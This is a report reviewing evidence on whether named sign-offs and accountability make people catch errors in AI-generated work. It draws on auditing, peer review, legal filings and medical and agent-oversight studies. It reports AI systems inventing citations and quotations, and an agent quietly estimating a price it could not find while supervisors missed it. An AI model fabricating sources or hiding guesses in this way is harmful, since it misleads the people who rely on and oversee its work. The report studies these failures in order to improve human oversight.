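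The retracted paper was mostly about where on the page people sign, so its failure doesn't prove that signing has no effect. But an organisation has no good reason to move the signature box to the top of its form. Putting it at the end also suits a statement like Holt's better, because she can't truthfully certify checks she hasn't done yet.

### What readers do with a partner's name

Readers might benefit from knowing the signer's name even if the audit is no better. Liu (2017), in *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts' Information*, found that financial analysts had better information about British companies after the signature rule took effect. Better auditing explained part of this improvement.

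American investors have reacted less. Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were less willing to invest in a company if its audit partner had another client that restated its accounts. In real markets, another study they cite found no significant trading around the filing of Form AP, even when a company had changed its partner. Investors can use the forms to list each partner's clients, but accounting errors take years to appear.

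Knowing who the partner is may not help much without such a record. Burke and colleagues found no evidence that partners' gender, education, workload or social connections predicted audit quality. An organisation that publishes its signers' names to help readers should therefore make it easy to find each signer's past work, including any corrections.

### Signed peer reviews

Scientific journals, unlike audit regulators, have run randomised trials of naming reviewers. Before a journal publishes a paper, it asks other researchers to look for faults, usually without telling the paper's authors who the reviewers are. An editor can choose at random which reviewers to ask to sign their reports and let the others stay anonymous.

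Godlee, Gale and Martyn came closest to measuring how well reviewers detect errors, in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (1998). They took a paper that the medical journal *BMJ* had already accepted, added eight deliberate weaknesses, known as seeded errors, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses, and asking them to sign made no difference to that number. The result might have been different among the 199 who did not reply.

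Other trials asked editors or authors to rate the reviews. Van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues (1999), in *Effect of Open Peer Review on Quality of Reviews and on Reviewers' Recommendations*, sent each of 125 papers to two reviewers and asked one, chosen at random, to reveal their name to the authors. The named and anonymous reviews were about equally good, took about as long and made similar recommendations. But 35% of the reviewers asked to be named declined to review, compared with 23% of the others. At those rates, an editor who needs two reviews has to send about 3.1 invitations on average instead of 2.6.

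Walsh, Rooney and colleagues got a better result at the *British Journal of Psychiatry* (*Open Peer Review*, 2000). They first asked reviewers whether they would be willing to sign, and 76% agreed. They then randomly assigned 408 manuscripts to signed or unsigned review by these volunteers. The signed reviews scored about 0.2 points higher on a five-point scale. They were also more polite, took longer and were more likely to recommend publication. The last difference is a bit worrying, since some signers may have been reluctant to offend colleagues who would know their names. The trial also didn't test how the other 24% would have reviewed if forced to sign.

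Van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans (2010) tested wider publicity in *Effect on Peer Review of Telling Reviewers That Their Signed Reviews Might Be Posted on the Web*. The *BMJ* already told authors who had reviewed their papers. The researchers told a random half of reviewers that their signed reports might also appear online. The two groups' quality ratings differed by 0.04 points, and the researchers had decided that a difference under 0.4 would not matter to an editor. By that standard, the gain in the psychiatry trial was also too small to matter. Reviewers who were told their reports might appear online spent about 25 minutes longer on them. More than half of the people the journal approached had refused to take part.

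These trials are better evidence on causes than the audit studies because signing was assigned at random. Peer review is also closer to checking an AI draft than auditing is, though a peer reviewer advises an editor and does not approve the work for release. An organisation that starts publishing its signers' names should expect more refusals and somewhat slower reviews, but should not count on catching more errors. If it needs scarce experts, such as the engineer who has yet to read chapter 5 of the bus report, it may do better to record their names internally than to lose them.

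### Code with a clear owner

Software companies can trace nearly every change in their code to a developer, and they often keep good records of failures. In *Don't Touch My Code!*, Bird, Nagappan and colleagues (2011) used such records from Microsoft's Windows Vista and Windows 7. For each component, they calculated the share of changes made by its most active developer and counted the minor contributors, who had each made less than 5% of the changes.

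Components with many minor contributors had more faults before release and more failures after it, while those where one developer had made a large share of the changes tended to have fewer. The pattern remained after the researchers accounted for each component's size, complexity and amount of changed code.

This is a correlation, because nobody assigned owners to components at random. A difficult component may need many specialists and also fail often. A component that already has faults attracts developers to repair it, and may keep failing after release. In both cases, appointing a single owner would not remove the cause of the failures. In *On the Usefulness of Ownership Metrics in Open-Source Software Projects*, Foucault, Teyton and colleagues (2015) studied seven open-source projects and also found a relationship between ownership and quality, but simpler measures such as a module's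 size were much better indicators of faults.

The Windows study also has less to do with publishing names than it may seem, because Microsoft could identify whoever made a change in either kind of component. The study compared concentrated work with scattered work. An owner who has made most of the changes knows the code well, which could explain fewer failures even if no one outside the team learns the owner's name.

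### Lawyers' names and invented cases

Lawyers' use of AI seems to be evidence against named accountability. Judges can punish lawyers for what they sign, as in *Ayinde* and *Del Biaggio*, yet invented citations keep appearing. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a Louisiana case in which a clerk caught fabricated quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that were invented or misrepresented, and fined him $1,000.

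The usual figure for such cases comes from a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher and lecturer in Paris. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material made up by an AI system, along with some in which AI use was only suspected. The total was 712 in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

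The number of new cases has been falling, and it is more informative than a running total, which can only rise. Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. He attributes the decline mostly to better AI tools. If he is right, it has little to do with lawyers worrying more about their reputations.

Some of the decline may also disappear as he finds more decisions. The quarterly figures add up to 1,390 cases for 2026, which leaves 944 from earlier years. His total at the end of December 2025 was over 200 lower than that, so he probably added many of the older decisions after that date.

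Neither the total nor the quarterly figures show how often lawyers file invented citations, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. Suppose that number rose from 10,000 to 100,000 in a year, while the number of those filings with invented cases rose from 100 to 500. The error rate would have fallen from 1% to 0.5%.

The count is incomplete. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions Noting Suspected AI* (2026) points out that many invented citations probably go unnoticed and that judges do not mention all the ones they notice. Most American decisions also come from state trial courts and never reach the databases researchers search. If judges and opposing lawyers check more citations, the count could rise even as lawyers become more careful.

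Many of the cases involve people representing themselves. They account for 30 of the 50 most recent decisions in Charlotin's database at the end of May 2026. The proportion is similar in Lee's (2026) *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, which classifies 64% of 100 confirmed or suspected British incidents under this group and 18% under lawyers or their firms. Lee warns that these shares do not show which group makes more errors. People who represent themselves also put their names on what they file, but they do not risk losing a licence.

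Science and Culture's *In Science Research, a Plague of Phony Citations Generated by AI* (2026) describes an analysis of 97 million references in scientific papers, in which the rate of fabrication was more than 12 times higher in 2025 than in 2023. Because this is a rate, growth in the number of papers can't explain the increase. Papers normally carry their authors' names, so naming the authors did not keep the rate from rising, though it might have risen even faster in anonymous papers.

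Court filings also lack an unsigned comparison group, because nearly all of them carry a name. Charlotin's count therefore can't show whether names prevent nine out of ten invented citations or none.

Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) describes a proposal by Oliver Roberts to make American courts report AI-related sanctions to a central office. That would give a better count of people caught. To estimate an error rate, somebody would also have to look up every citation in a random sample of filings.

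## Deciding to whom the signer answers, and for what

In the *BMJ* trial, asking reviewers to sign their reports did not change how many planted weaknesses they found. This may be because peer reviewers rarely have to explain how they read a paper, whether or not they sign. With a name, people know whom to question, but signers are accountable only if they expect to be questioned. Psychologists have studied this expectation for decades and found that it can improve people's judgment or make it worse.

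### When accountability helps

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed this research in an article with 190 references. Accountability reduced some biases, left others alone and made some stronger. People were most likely to think hard and question their own reasoning under these conditions:

- Before forming an opinion, they learned that they would have to explain it.
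- They did not know the audience's own view of the matter.
- They expected the audience to be well informed and to care about accuracy.
- They expected questions about how they reached their judgment, more than about whether it produced a particular result.
- They thought the audience had a legitimate reason to ask.

In a 2017 interview with Government Executive, Philip Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. For accountability to improve it, he said, people need to answer to an audience they respect and whose views they don't know, without feeling pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

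The condition about unknown views means that the signer should know the audience wants the work to be right, but not which conclusion it would like. For example, an analyst who expects questions about bus cuts, but doesn't know whether the questioner favours them, has to prepare for objections from both sides.

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested several of these conditions on 325 people, who gave their positions on four political issues, including the death penalty and a freeze on nuclear weapons. The researchers promised some participants complete anonymity, while the others expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. Some of this second group knew nothing about the other person's politics, and the rest knew the person was consistently liberal or conservative. Participants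 also wrote down their thoughts on each issue, either before or after taking a position.

Two scorers then rated the thoughts for complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. A score of 1 means that the writer considered only one side, 3 that the writer saw merit in both, and 5 that the writer worked out when each side's argument applies. These were the average scores:

| Whom the participant expected to answer to | Wrote thoughts before taking a position | Wrote thoughts after taking a position |
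|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People thought in the most complex way when they expected questions from someone whose views they didn't know, but only if they had not yet taken a position. If they had already taken one, the same expectation made their thinking simpler, and they spent their effort justifying their position.

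Participants who knew the other person's politics tended to shift their own position towards that person's. On a seven-point scale, where higher numbers are more liberal, the average position was 5.49 among people expecting a liberal, 4.80 among those expecting nobody and 4.37 among those expecting a conservative. The shift largely disappeared when people had to take a position before writing down their thoughts, so they seem to have reasoned their way towards the other person's view. The researchers had thought the shift might instead be a quick, automatic way to avoid an argument. A signer who adopts a manager's opinion through such reasoning may sincerely believe it.

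The experiment measured how complex people's thinking was, not how accurate it was. None of the four issues has a right answer that a scorer could look up. Even the highest-scoring group averaged only about 2, halfway between seeing one side and seeing both. These scores are little help in predicting how many invented books a signer would notice.

They do bear on the value of a signature, though. All the accountable participants signed their names, while the anonymous ones used a five-digit code, so a signature went with the most complex thinking in the table and also with the simplest. (The people who wrote their thoughts first signed only afterwards.)

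Accountable participants were more nervous than anonymous ones (4.30 against 3.11 on a seven-point scale), but they also liked the experiment more (4.16 against 3.37). This is slight evidence that accountability won't scare off an organisation's reviewers, although nobody in the experiment had a licence or a job to lose.

### What goes wrong when a condition is missing

An audience with known views encourages conformity. *Do the Right Thing* describes an experiment in which people who worked in advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise what was acceptable to the people they answered to rather than the most accurate information.

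Something similar could happen with a sign-off. Suppose a manager who obviously wants to close a bus route commissions a report on it. A signer who answers to that manager may check every figure that counts against closure and approve the others unchecked. The signer could then examine a respectable share of the figures overall and still miss the errors that suit the manager.

People tend to justify themselves when they are questioned after making a decision. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter about intelligence agencies, cite research in which accountability made people more defensive and more willing to keep investing in a failing plan. In *Ayinde*, the barrister was asked for copies of the cases after she had signed the document, when she could no longer check them and quietly take them out. She had to admit a serious mistake or find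 some way to explain it.

People reviewing AI-generated work may take a position earlier than they realise. A reader may agree with a fluent draft that recommends closing the route by page three. To meet the timing condition, an organisation should therefore tell signers whom they will answer to before they open the draft. This condition is harder to apply to the person who prompted the AI system, because they may have had a view before the draft existed.

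When a signer answers to people who know little about the subject, impressing them is easier than informing them. Tetlock and Mellers report a worry that analysts will put effort into persuading their superiors that their methods are rigorous, leaving less for understanding the world. A signer might produce a long list of mostly trivial checks. Tetlock and Mellers also cite evidence that accountable people can give more weight to barely relevant information. AI drafts often contain a lot of such information, so this could be a problem for their reviewers, though the cited research long predates such drafts.

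Hall (2015) lists further harms that researchers have linked to accountability, including more stereotyping by age, wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations. The flawed evaluations give some reason to doubt that accountability will make people better judges of other people's work.

### Caution and skill

Accountability can also make people more averse to risk and ambiguity. This aversion is hard to distinguish from better checking, because a nervous signer also catches more errors.

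Tetlock and Mellers explain the difference with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they raise the alarm. In their example, analysts look for countries that are secretly developing nuclear weapons. Some innocent countries look suspicious and some guilty ones don't, so even excellent analysts will make mistakes. Equally skilled analysts can make different mistakes if they need different amounts of evidence before raising the alarm. Accountability may change only how much evidence they need.

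The same thing can happen with footnotes. In an invented example, a report has 200 footnotes, 10 of them false, and two signers are equally good at spotting a suspicious one.

| | Footnotes queried | False ones caught | Sound ones queried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed signer | 15 | 6 | 9 |
| Nervous signer | 34 | 8 | 26 |

In the detection formula, the nervous signer's recognition rate is 80% and the relaxed signer's is 60%. But the nervous signer is no more skilled, and the two extra catches come with 17 more false alarms. If the signer looks up every footnote they query, the checking takes an hour or two. If they delete the footnotes they doubt instead, readers lose 26 sound references.

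Signers have a big advantage over the nuclear analysts because they can check a reference by opening the cited book, whereas an analyst usually can't get an honest answer by asking a foreign government. Accountability that gets signers to open the book makes them better at telling true references from false ones, not just more suspicious. It should therefore help more with references, quotations and sums than with claims that nobody can verify before release, such as a forecast of passenger numbers in 2035.

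### Judging the process or the outcome

An organisation can hold signers accountable for how they checked the work (process accountability) or for how the work turned out (outcome accountability). If the work contains quotations, for example, a signer under process accountability has to explain how they verified them, while a signer under outcome accountability is held responsible if a reader finds a false one.

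Most of the laboratory evidence favours process accountability. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, review experiments in which it made people search for information more thoroughly, estimate probabilities better and become less inclined to keep investing in failing projects. One explanation is that people who know a defensible procedure will protect them are under less stress, and so think more flexibly, than people who will be blamed for any bad result. Another is that people held accountable for outcomes know they have to be right but aren't told how.

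There is also a statistical reason to prefer it for sign-offs, which is that a signer's record of errors says very little about their checking. In the earlier example, 5% of drafts contained a serious error. Suppose readers eventually discover a quarter of the errors that escape, and a signer approves 20 drafts without reading any of them:

**chance of a clean record = (1 − 0.05 × 0.25)²⁰ ≈ 78%**

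A careful signer who catches half of the errors has a clean record about 88% of the time. A manager who looks only at outcomes can hardly tell this signer from a less careful one. The manager could probably tell them apart by spending ten minutes asking how they checked the references.

People can also manipulate outcome accountability. Tetlock and Mellers describe division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose each year. The managers adjusted the timing of shipments and prepaid for services so that earnings rose steadily, at the company's expense. Signers could similarly choose the easiest documents or persuade a colleague that an invented reference was only a typing error.

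But Tetlock and Mellers warn that process accountability can turn into a ritual that deflects awkward questions from outsiders. Everyone follows the approved steps and can prove it after a failure. The lawyer in *Del Biaggio* similarly pointed to his office's protocol.

The later experiments also complicate the case for process accountability. Patil and colleagues cite one by de Langhe and colleagues (2011), in which outcome accountability made people worse at simple tasks they could work through analytically, but better at tasks that required considering many features together. Comparing a quotation with its original is an analytical task, but deciding whether a whole chapter makes sense is closer to the second kind, so a signer might do that better with less attention to procedure. This is only an analogy, since de Langhe's participants were not reviewing documents.

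Other research cited by Patil and colleagues found that the pressure to justify a procedure can narrow people's thinking and make them more easily swayed by decoys, which are inferior options that make similar but slightly better ones look attractive. In another experiment, people who had to be accurate relied less on the experimenters' rule and looked for something better. Patil and colleagues take this to suggest that outcome accountability can encourage ingenuity. Ingenuity is useful when the official procedure is bad, but abandoning a good procedure can easily increase errors.

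Patil and colleagues also criticise the laboratory evidence because, in most of the experiments, people under process accountability did not know what their evaluators considered a good procedure. They had to find one they could defend to anybody, which encourages careful thought. People in organisations usually know what their evaluators expect, because someone has given them a checklist. They can satisfy the evaluator by following the list, even if it leaves out the most important check.

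The other problem is that experimenters treated the two groups differently. People under process accountability usually expected an interview about how they had made their decisions, which suggests that somebody was interested in their thinking. Many people under outcome accountability never met an interviewer and just received a bonus for good results. Some of the advantage of process accountability may have come from this more respectful treatment. Even small changes in wording can matter, such as "we ask that you explain" instead of "you will be required to explain".

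A combination therefore seems better than either kind alone. Tetlock and Mellers give the example of some financial firms, which reward traders for their profits only if they stay within set risk limits. A trader who makes a lot of money by breaking the limits can still be dismissed. The equivalent for signers would be a short list of compulsory checks, such as opening every reference, followed by questions that go beyond the list. The organisation would also tell signers about errors that readers find later, and use those errors to improve the list.

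The way Linux maintainers question contributors already has some of these features. A maintainer knows the subject, can ask about anything in the submission, and cares whether the code works. Contributors know all this before they submit.

### People supervising automated aids

The experiments above mostly involved people thinking about problems alone or with others. Fewer researchers have tested accountability in people who supervise a machine, which is closer to checking an AI draft.

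They distinguish two kinds of error. An omission error occurs when the machine fails to report a problem and the person doesn't notice it either. A commission error occurs when the person follows a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it against other information, or despite contradictory information. A signer who accepts an invented reference makes something like a commission error, while overlooking a caveat because the draft left it out is something like an omission error.

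*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a typical task. Students used a joystick to follow a moving target on a screen while also watching a map and four gauges. An automated aid announced events and recommended which button to press. The students knew that the aid was sometimes wrong and that the gauges and map were always right, so they could have caught every bad recommendation by looking elsewhere on the screen. In a version with no accountability treatment, students still followed an average of 3.9 out of 6 bad recommendations.

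Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that some forms of accountability reduced both kinds of error in a simulated flight task, namely holding students accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. This is among the most encouraging results for sign-offs, because the experimenters imposed the accountability, and an organisation could do the same. However, the students had all the information they needed in front of them, which is rarely true of someone checking a consultant's report.

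The results for professional pilots were less encouraging. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues asked pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits to fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. The accountability the researchers imposed had no significant effect on performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors.

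In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) report that both students and pilots who regarded themselves as accountable for their strategies checked the automation significantly more often and made significantly fewer errors than those who did not.

The researchers did not assign the feeling of accountability at random, so their results don't show that organisations only need to make people feel accountable. Conscientious pilots may check their instruments more and also be more likely to say that they feel accountable, without the feeling causing the checking. Double-checking may also make a pilot feel more accountable. If conscientiousness explains the pattern, organisations would do better to choose signers who already check things, since adding a signature line would not make the others careful.

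The imposed accountability may also have failed because the pilots already had plenty. An airline pilot answers to an employer and a regulator, and can die in a crash. Having to answer an experimenter's questions adds little to that, just as publishing American audit partners' names may have added little to the threat of lawsuits. If so, accountability should help junior staff who expect no consequences more than professionals whose careers already depend on the work.

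In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance in a Visual Search Task?*, Shah and Bliss (2017) had 52 undergraduates identify targets in a simulated combat task, with help from an automated aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. They held some of the students accountable. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among the students held accountable.

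The most likely explanation is that the accountable students came to trust the unreliable aid less. If so, accountability should matter most when the software makes many mistakes. Current AI systems are often right far more than 60% of the time, which leaves fewer errors for a more careful reviewer to catch. Reviewers may also find it harder to stay vigilant when most of their extra checking turns up nothing. The experiment divided 52 students among four combinations of reliability and accountability, so it can't settle much on its own.

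In most experiments on accountability, the researcher is in the room, and people may behave better because an authority figure is watching. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, removed the researcher. Forty people played a computer game in which they could share resources with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and Wilkins told the other half that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly in how many resources they shared, in their own scores and in the partner's score, but not in the combined score or in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions.

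So expecting an interview can change how people deal with a machine even if nobody is watching, but in this case the person and machine together did not do detectably better. Wilkins tested eleven outcomes on a small sample and described the results as inconclusive. They are still relevant to remote work, where a signer often checks a draft alone.

### Telling people they are responsible

Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, studied something very close to the wording of a sign-off form. Participants chose suitable job applicants using an AI-based dashboard that analysed the applicants' data and made recommendations. The researchers gave some participants general information about the system, told others that it could make errors, and told a further group that they were responsible for the decision. They also varied whether the dashboard showed detailed or heavily summarised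 data.

Participants who were told about possible errors checked the recommendations more intensively and rated their own decisions more highly. Those who were told about their responsibility showed neither increase, which surprised the researchers. Across the experiment, people who checked more tended to choose more suitable applicants.

That last result is a correlation, so it doesn't show that the warning improved the choices. Better recruiters may simply check more. But the failure of the responsibility message is evidence against forms on which the signer ticks a box marked "I accept responsibility". Such a box doesn't show where the errors might be. Telling someone that a decision is their responsibility is also weaker than telling them that an expert will ask how they made it.

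A better form would describe the errors that the system in use tends to make. For a report like Deloitte's, it could warn that the software invents plausible titles and attributes them to real academics. This helps with both parts of the detection formula, since the signer learns which material to examine and what a mistake looks like. Kupfer and colleagues also recommend showing data in less summarised form. For a written report, that could mean giving the signer the cited passages as well as the software's summary of them.

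### Choosing advice that is easy to defend

People who use an automated aid may also worry about how others will view their use of it. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla examine this in managers who receive advice from either a human or an algorithm. An operating decision, such as how much stock to order, mainly affects the business. A reporting decision, such as an estimate in the company's accounts, involves more accountability because it also has to satisfy outsiders.

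They ask whether knowing the adviser's past accuracy affects managers' reliance on human and algorithmic advice differently in these two situations. They argue that managers making a reporting decision may think about how much the people they answer to will value the algorithm's advice. Accountability often leads to more effort and better decisions, but trying to anticipate someone else's preferences can make a decision worse.

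A client's opinion of AI could bias the signer for or against the software. A signer whose client distrusts AI may replace a correct figure from the software with a colleague's rougher estimate, because relying on a colleague is easier to defend. If the client has just spent millions on the software, the signer may hesitate to contradict it. Questions about process, such as "how did you compare the two figures?", would help, provided the person asking has no preference between them.

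### A trial in progress

*Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Dharanikota and Ilango, 2026) is a registered trial that separates some of these effects. Participants predict product demand from two numerical features. One group works without help, and the other four receive forecasts from an AI tool. The researchers vary what they tell these four groups about the tool's reliability and about whether the participant or a separate analytics team is responsible for its errors. They plan to recruit about 400 people, 80 per group, and to run the trial until December 2027.

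The main outcome is how far people move towards the tool's advice:

**weight on advice = (final forecast − initial forecast) ÷ (AI forecast − initial forecast)**

Someone who first predicts sales of 100, sees an AI forecast of 140 and settles on 130 has a weight on advice of 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. A lower weight can mean that someone ignored good advice, so the researchers also measure how far the final forecasts are from the true demand.

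A second experiment, also with about 400 people, will divide accountability into three parts: who takes the blame for errors, whether anyone monitors performance, and whether users can challenge what the AI system produces. Organisations would benefit from knowing which of these matters, because blaming someone takes little effort, while monitoring takes staff time and a process for challenging the system may take months to set up.

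The researchers have not yet published results from the trial. According to the registry, the intervention started in January 2026, more than two months before they registered the trial, so it is unclear whether they fixed their plan before they saw any data.

Even a clear result from this trial would not settle the question for written reports, because the tool it tests produces numbers. The aids in the earlier experiments announced events in a flight simulator, helped to identify targets, shared resources in a game or ranked job applicants, and none wrote a long report. Tracing a quotation can take an afternoon, far longer than checking a gauge, so accountability would have to motivate much more work to have the same effect. An experiment on sign-offs would need to give people an AI draft with known errors, vary whom they answer to and for what, and count the errors they miss.

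### Two ways to sign the bus report

Until someone runs such an experiment, an organisation has to apply the conditions by analogy. Anna Holt's employer could arrange her sign-off on the bus report in very different ways.

In one version, Holt's head of department sends her the draft at four on Thursday afternoon. He writes that it looks excellent and that the client expects it on Friday. He has already told the client that the report will recommend closing two routes. Holt's name will appear on the cover below the words "I accept responsibility". Nobody will ask her about the report unless the client complains, and then the head of department will ask how she let the error through.

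This arrangement makes Holt the named signer and exposes her to consequences, but it doesn't meet most of the conditions. She knows which conclusion her boss wants. He may not know enough about passenger forecasts to tell a good check from a poor one, and any questions will come after she has committed herself. They will also be about the outcome, which depends partly on whether the client looks at the right page. She might respond by skimming the report and adding a few caveats to chapter 5.

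In the other version, Holt's employer tells her before she receives the draft that an analyst from another office will question her about it before release. She doesn't know who the analyst will be or what they think of the two routes. The analyst will know the field and have access to the sources. They will pick a few references and figures, ask how she checked them, and ask what worries her most about the report. Holt also receives a short description of the errors the software usually makes.

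Holt now has a reason to open the books, because she can't predict which ones the analyst will choose. Admitting that she didn't check the 2020 passenger counts is safer than bluffing, as long as her employer doesn't punish such admissions. If the analyst finds a false reference, Holt can still correct it without having to defend a published report. The arrangement also works if her name isn't on the cover, since the analyst knows who she is.

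Twenty minutes of questions about each of 1,000 reports would take the analysts about 333 hours. Questioning signers about one report in five, chosen at random after they have finished checking, would reduce this to about 67 hours and still give them some reason to prepare every time. None of the experiments described here tested how low the chance of being questioned can go before people stop preparing.

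## Checking the work before signing

Anna Holt may open all 58 works on the bus report's reference list if she expects questions from an analyst. But expecting questions won't help her recognise a mistake in chapter 5, because she isn't qualified to judge the engineering estimates there. In several studies, most of them from medicine, even competent reviewers often missed more than half of the errors in AI-generated work.

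### Doctors reviewing AI-generated text

One of the lowest detection rates comes from a September 2026 study in the journal *npj Digital Medicine*. It tested junior clinicians in simulated encounters, using medical information generated by GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. The information contained hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) reports that the clinicians detected 15.8% of the hallucinations, and that 13% of the clinicians detected none.

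The juniors did no better when the clinical stakes were higher. This result doesn't apply directly to signatures, which raise the stakes for the signer rather than the patient. But it suggests that people can care more about a case and still not know which sentence is false. Ashoo, a doctor himself, warns that experienced physicians might do better.

In 2025 Biro and colleagues tested practising doctors on a more routine task. Twenty primary care physicians received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply they could edit before "sending", and four of the drafts contained errors, according to PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the physicians dealt with the errors inadequately, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce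 critical errors* (2025). Medical Economics adds that all but one sent at least one reply containing an error. Even so, 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

The range of 13 to 15 seems to refer to the four separate errors, which would mean the physicians caught 25% to 35% of them. Only about seven to nine physicians sent each faulty draft unedited, so several others must have changed the wording but left the error in. An organisation that treats edits as proof of a proper review would therefore be wrong quite often.

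Review can also work very well. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on software that turns speech into medical notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in such notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The reviewer's own knowledge may explain much of the difference. In another study it cites, a speech-recognition system changed the instructed wear time for an orthodontic facemask from at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. An orthodontist who had just given that instruction would probably notice the error. Holt wasn't on the buses when someone counted the passengers, so she would have trouble telling whether the count was wrong.

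### What wrong advice does to an expert

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2026), Qazi and colleagues studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual resources. The researchers put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases, but only for a randomly chosen half of the doctors.

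Doctors who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others.

The 14-point loss probably understates the harm from bad advice. Only half of the cases had flawed recommendations, so if scores on the other half were unaffected, the loss on the flawed ones was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician also reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, and the rest could hardly have been misled by it.

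Zwaan and colleagues replied that the trial shows the effect of wrong information, not automation bias. The trial can't distinguish the two, because no group of doctors received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. An experiment by Gaube and colleagues gives the objection some support. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* summarises it as finding that wrong diagnostic advice made physicians less accurate whether they thought it came from an AI system or a radiologist.

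The distinction affects the remedy more than the harm. Warning doctors about machines should help if they trust machines too much. But if any plausible falsehood misleads them, they need a way to check the advice, and a signer who distrusts AI in general may be no better at finding the false sentence. All 44 doctors in the trial had AI training, so it can't show how untrained doctors would have done, although Ashoo takes it to show that the training made no difference.

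Expertise offers some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

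| Radiologists | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Mammograms rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience hardly mattered when the suggestions were good. But the most experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the least experienced when the suggestions were bad, though they still got most of those mammograms wrong. An organisation that judges potential signers by how they do with good drafts could therefore fail to tell an expert from a beginner.

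### People checking AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching websites and filling in forms. A person who signs off on the result has to judge it and may also have to judge a long record of how the agent reached it.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this kind of checking, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Participants used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that operates a web browser and shows a log of its actions with screenshots.

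In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer, even though a person was supervising. In six of the attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

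In the second study, participants reviewed tasks that an agent had already finished using GPT-4o and judged whether its answers were correct. The researchers compared three ways of summarising the agent's work: a flowchart of its steps, a written summary with statements linked to screenshots, and a specification listing what a correct answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the written summary and 65% with the specification. Each format was used with different tasks, so some of this gap may be due to easier tasks.

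People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's steps looked reasonable. A flowchart makes it easy to confirm that the agent visited the right kind of website, but not that it read the page correctly.

For the third study, the researchers ran the agent with GPT-5 and built a display that linked a specification to the full log. Participants judged 77% of the answers correctly with this display and 73% with the ordinary log. The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the small gain came entirely from no longer rejecting correct ones. With the new display, they found errors in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it, rating their confidence at 4.8 instead of 3.6 on a seven-point scale.

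These differences are uncertain because the study had only 12 participants. Still, an organisation that bought such a display might see its signers work faster and feel more confident but miss as many errors as before. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the display's green ticks contributed to the false confidence.

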